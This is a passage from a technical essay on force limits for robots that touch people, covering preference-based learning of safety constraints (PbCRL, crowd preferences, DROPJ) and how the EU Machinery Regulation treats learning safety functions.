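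People also get used to pressure. Block and Kuchenbecker mention the Squeeze Machine, whose users press themselves between two foam panels and gradually increase the pressure as they grow more comfortable. That can be a sensible way to begin, but if a massage robot takes each session's force as the next starting point, small requests can add up, as they could with the bathing robot. A user who always asks for 10% more will go from 60 N to over 100 N in six sessions, perhaps without ever deciding to accept 100 N. An outer limit that doesn't depend on past sessions prevents this, and displaying the force in newtons would at least make the change visible.

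Finally, a person who agreed to a firm massage must be able to withdraw consent while the robot is pressing. A stop button is of little use to someone who has fainted, or whose arms are pinned or too weak to press it. HuggieBot's main release signal is safer in this respect because the user only has to let go. Similarly, a massage robot could give the user a soft grip to hold and press above a moderate force only while the user squeezes it. If the user fell asleep, as many people do during a massage, the robot would continue gently instead of stopping or continuing at full strength.

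*Shoulder-wearable soft robot for assisting older adults in scapular stretching* describes a robot that combines a user's choice of force with a fixed maximum. The user sets how hard the cables pull. If the user moves and the tension rises above that setting, the controller starts to slacken the cables within 25 milliseconds. If the tension reaches the maximum, the robot loosens the cables and ends the stretch. During the tests, an experimenter also stayed within 2 metres of the user.

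The same structure would suit massage, with a different maximum for each body part and tip. A designer could set the ordinary maximum low enough to be safe for users whose health is unknown. A clinician or trained therapist could then unlock a higher one for a particular person after checking their sensation, bone strength and use of medication that increases bleeding.

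## Learning the safety limit itself from preferences

The maker of a massage robot has to choose the robot's maximum force without a standard table to rely on. Some researchers propose learning such limits from people too, so that human judgements determine both which behaviour is better and which is unacceptable. So far they have tested the idea on simulated robots, simulated cars and language models, but not on robots that touch people.

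### From a learned reward to a learned cost

Earlier methods inferred constraints from expert demonstrations by looking for rules that would explain the experts' behaviour. Good demonstrations are hard to obtain, so later researchers turned to comparisons. For language models, Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2024) used comparisons of how helpful answers were to train a reward model, and separate comparisons of how harmless they were to train a cost model that constrained the maximisation of reward. In the same year, Reddy Chirra and colleagues introduced RLSF for control tasks, which learns from human feedback whether each moment of a run has a cost of 0 or 1.

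Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, present a method called PbCRL. It learns from comparisons between runs and from a label that marks each run as safe or unsafe. If $\hat C(A)$ is the learned total cost of run $A$, the model assumes

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\hat C(B)-\hat C(A)\big),\qquad P(A\text{ is safe})=\sigma\big(-\hat C(A)\big).$$

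The formula for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model with the sign reversed, because a lower cost is better. The formula for safety labels compares the run with a hypothetical run exactly at the limit, which has a cost of zero. The safety labels therefore set the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone cannot do. The policy then maximises its reward while a Lagrange multiplier pushes the average learned cost down to zero or below.

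### Why a correct ranking can give the wrong limit

A limit on the average cost depends on how bad the bad runs are, which a ranking doesn't show. Suppose the limit is an average of 20 collisions per run. If nine runs out of ten have 10 collisions each and the tenth has 150, the average is 24, which is over the limit.

| | Each of the nine ordinary runs | The bad run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
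| Collisions above or below the limit | −10 | +130 | +4 |
| Learned cost with the right proportions | −1 | +13 | +0.4 |
| Learned cost with the right ranking and labels only | −1 | +3 | −0.6 |

In the last row, every run has the correct rank and the correct sign. But the average is below zero, so a policy that breaks the true limit appears to satisfy it.

Li and colleagues argue that ordinary Bradley-Terry models tend to make this mistake. True safety costs are often heavy-tailed, with a few runs having very high costs because one collision tends to lead to others. The learned costs are more symmetric, so their average is too low.

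The shape of the formula probably contributes to this. The formula predicts that people will choose the worse of two runs 0.7% of the time if the runs differ in cost by 5, and about 0.005% of the time if they differ by 10. A few hundred comparisons can't reliably distinguish these cases, even though one difference is twice the other.

### What PbCRL changes

PbCRL's main change is to add a "dead zone" above the limit, so that training pushes the cost of an unsafe run above a margin $\delta$ instead of just above zero. For an unsafe run with a learned cost of 1, a margin of 1 nearly doubles the upward push, from 0.27 to 0.50. Li and colleagues prove that the margin gives unsafe runs higher costs than ordinary training does. The proof assumes that training can adjust each run's cost separately, and it doesn't show that the costs rise by the right amount.

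The amount depends on the margin $\delta$. In two navigation tasks, 0.1 was too small, 2 made the robot too cautious, and 1 worked best. The researchers could judge this because they had the true costs from the simulator, which nobody would have for a limit that exists only in people's judgements.

During policy training, PbCRL also adjusts $\delta$ so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share in newly labelled runs. This corrects how often the model predicts violations but not how severe it predicts they are. If a robot exceeds a 60 N limit in 1% of contacts, the share is the same whether those contacts reach 61 N or 300 N.

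Another new term pushes the model to spread its costs further apart. Doubling every cost doesn't change which policies have an average cost below zero, but it gives the policy a stronger learning signal. In one task, the true cost halfway through training was 18.4 with this term and 24.8 without it. The final costs were almost the same, but the robot earned more reward with the term.

### Results against a version that knows the true cost

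Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six simulated robot tasks. Three robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other three tasks a robot had to navigate around obstacles, with a cost of 1 for each collision. They compared it with RLSF, with an ordinary Bradley-Terry cost model and with a standard method that received the true cost. These are the average true costs in the navigation tasks:

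| Task | Limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

PbCRL's average cost was within the limit in all six tasks, while the ordinary model's exceeded it in five. PbCRL earned nearly as much reward as the method given the true cost in two of the navigation tasks, but a third less when pushing an object. RLSF stayed well within the limits but achieved little. Its learned cost in the goal task was about 90 when the true cost was 8. A judgement about a long run doesn't show which moments were unsafe, so RLSF may also have assigned costs to harmless ones.

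In the button task, the ordinary model's mistake was hard to notice. As with the wrongly learned feeding and scratching rewards, accuracy did not reveal it, since the model scored 82%, slightly higher than PbCRL's 80%. The average learned cost of its policy was also just below zero, which counts as safe under the model, but the policy had 27% more collisions than the limit allowed.

Several features of the test made the task easier than learning a limit from people. A program generated all the labels from the true cost, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes consistent, noise-free feedback. The initial dataset came from runs of a learner of the type that receives the true cost. PbCRL also used 20,000 queries per task, which one person would need about 56 hours to answer at ten seconds each.

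The last 2,000 of those queries came during policy training. In both tasks where the researchers tried leaving them out, PbCRL exceeded the limit, with costs of 22.7 against a limit of 20 and 37.5 against 35. Collecting these labels on a real person would mean applying contact while the learned limit was still too loose.

Even with a perfect cost model, individual runs could exceed the limit, because PbCRL constrains only the average cost across runs. A designer could instead put a learned force limit into a safety filter, but the filter would enforce a wrong limit as strictly as a correct one.

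### Safety rules that a crowd shares

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to learn safety without separate safety labels. They assume that people want different things from a robot but agree on what is unsafe. One user might want it to go left and another to go right, while both reject any route through a forbidden area. Comparisons from many users should then reveal the rule those users share.

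The simplest approach is to fit one reward to everyone's comparisons and add it to the reward for a new task. Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data, such a reward ranks every safe run above every unsafe one if the penalty for an unsafe moment is large enough. But the learned reward also reflects the goals of the users who supplied the most data, and the result depends heavily on how much weight the learned reward is given.

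They therefore train a set of skills, each matching the preferences of one kind of user. A second policy chooses among these skills to maximise the new task's reward. If every skill is safe, switching between them should be safe too. In six simulated environments, the two versions of this method earned 92% and 93% of the reward of a method with access to the true safety signal, and caused 2% to 3% of the violations of a policy trained on the task reward alone.

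The comparisons again came from a program. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the labels at random, violations rose but task reward barely changed. Someone who monitored only whether the robot finished its task could therefore miss the increase in violations.

Assuming that people share a rule works better for collisions than for pressure, because pain thresholds differ so much between people. A rule that nearly everyone shares would exclude only forces that nearly everyone finds painful, so it would still allow forces that hurt more sensitive people.

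The skill method could make this worse. It might learn a gentle washing skill from one user and a firm one from another. If firm washing finishes sooner, the policy that chooses between them will favour the firm skill, even for the user who finds it painful. The designer would have to restrict the choice to skills that suit the person being washed.

### Asking why one behaviour is better

People can also say whether safety was the reason for their choice. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested this with real people and a simulated racing car. Their method, DROPJ, works as follows:

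1. It trains a simulator on recorded drives, including some in which the car leaves the road.
2. A person drives in the learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately makes mistakes.
3. The person sees pairs of short clips from these drives and says whether each is safe. If both are, the person also says which is better.
4. A reward model learns from the answers, and the car plans its route with the reward model and the simulator.

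The reason changes the reward model's target. The target probability is 100% for a safe clip compared with an unsafe one, and 75% for the preferred clip when both are safe. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 1.1 gives 75%, but no finite difference gives 100%, so training keeps widening the score gap between safe and unsafe clips.

With 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes to answer, the car left the road significantly less often than cars trained on preferences alone. It also drove more slowly through bends and covered less of the track than the best of those cars. When the researchers narrowed the road, the car tried to stay on it even if that meant stopping.

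This is a strong preference for safety, but it isn't a limit, because safety and progress still contribute to one score. Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that the learned reward prioritises safety. The proof shows that safety answers have more influence during training when the model is uncertain, but it doesn't rule out progress outweighing safety.

Corrupting 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips had little effect on the method's performance, but performance collapsed once more than about 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. This could be a serious problem for someone with reduced sensation, who might label many harmful contacts as safe.

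A second person answered the same questions and contradicted the first in only 2% of the safety-related cases that both answered. The car trained on the second person's answers still stayed on the road but drove closer to the edge slightly more often, probably because that person had accepted more borderline clips. For a robot that touches people, a similar difference between two judges could change the learned force limit by several newtons.

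### What preferences can't reveal about contact

Safety labels only narrow a force limit to a range. If someone accepts 30 N and rejects 40 N, the limit is somewhere in between, and locating it more precisely takes more contacts in that range. The result also applies only to similar contacts. A limit learned with a soft pad may be dangerous with a narrow tip, unless the model has learned how contact area changes the effect of force.

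Rare injuries are even harder to learn about from preferences. Suppose a washing robot injures someone in one of every 10,000 contacts. A person who makes 500 comparisons experiences 1,000 contacts and has about a 90% chance of no injury. Yet a robot that makes 1,000 contacts a day would injure someone about once every ten days. The racing experiment included rare failures on purpose, which nobody could do with injuries to patients.

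People also can't label a harm they haven't experienced, such as a rib fracture that another 20 N would cause. As with massage, evidence about injury has to come from other sources, such as medical records, tissue tests and clinicians.

Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest a partial solution for catastrophic states, in which people label the states close to a cliff as unsafe so that the robot never needs an example of falling off. For contact, people could label the onset of discomfort, which is much safer to explore than injury. The robot would then learn a comfort threshold, which would protect against injury only where discomfort reliably comes first.

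Learning inside a simulator would also spare people the bad contacts, but their labels would show only what looks too hard.

### Where a learned limit could still help

Learned limits make the most sense where fixed ones are poor or missing, as they are for rubbing and long sessions. A learned cost function could combine force, contact area, duration and body part, which a table with one number per body part cannot do. It could also reflect changes in the person, such as a shoulder that is sore today.

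Designers without such data have to guess a limit, which isn't necessarily safer than learning one from preferences. If a person's discomfort begins below the guessed limit, even a rough personal threshold would be an improvement. The argument for raising a limit this way is weaker, because setting it too high can injure someone.

### What EU law requires of safety functions that learn

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, addresses safety functions that learn. As corrected later in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027. It treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component if the software is sold separately.

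Manufacturers normally assess for themselves whether their machines conform. A European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories for which an outside body must take part. Two concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, cite opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data as the reasons. If an outside body has already assessed a separately sold component, a machine doesn't need another outside assessment merely because it contains that component.

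A force limit that keeps changing with a user's feedback would probably fall into these categories if the robot relies on it to prevent injury. It is less clear whether they cover a limit that the manufacturer learns once and then freezes. The recitals exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions. A frozen network no longer learns, but it may not count as only carrying out programmed functions, because no engineer programmed its limit directly.

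The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover risks from intended changes in the machine's behaviour over its lifetime. For a learned force limit, this means assessing the values it might reach later as well as its value at sale. This assessment is much easier if the software can't raise the limit above a fixed maximum. A later change the manufacturer did not plan can require a new assessment if it creates or increases a risk and calls for significant new protective measures.

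In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed how these rules fit with the AI Act. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. The January 2027 date is unchanged, so the outside assessments begin before the new AI requirements have to apply.

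The amendment also clarifies that a system has a safety function under the AI Act only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended only for convenience or user assistance don't qualify. For some care robots, other EU laws may take precedence over the Machinery Regulation, which doesn't apply to risks that more specific EU legislation covers.

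### A learned limit or a learned choice below a fixed one

The legal distinction matches a choice that the designer has to make. The robot can use the learned value as its only limit, or it can use that value to choose among forces below a fixed limit. The two designs respond differently to errors:

| What is wrong | Learned limit only | Learned choice below a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| The learned value is too high | Nothing else stops the force from becoming dangerous | The force can rise only to the fixed limit |
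| The learned value is too low | The robot may be unable to do the task | The same |
| The fixed limit is too high for this person | Doesn't arise | Protection depends on the learned value |
| The fixed limit is lower than this person wants | Doesn't arise | The robot refuses the extra force |

For most robots that touch people, I think it is better to fix the safety limit and learn comfort preferences below it than to learn the limit itself. An unpleasant contact or an unfinished massage is usually easier to put right than an injury. Ordinary software can also enforce a fixed limit.

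That division works only if the fixed limit alone is safe for the person. Suppose a robot has a fixed limit of 60 N and serves a frail patient who could be injured at 40 N. If the manufacturer relies on a learned threshold of 30 N to protect this patient, the threshold performs a safety function, even if the manual lists it as a comfort setting. The manufacturer would then have to lower the fixed limit for this patient or have the learned threshold assessed as a safety function.
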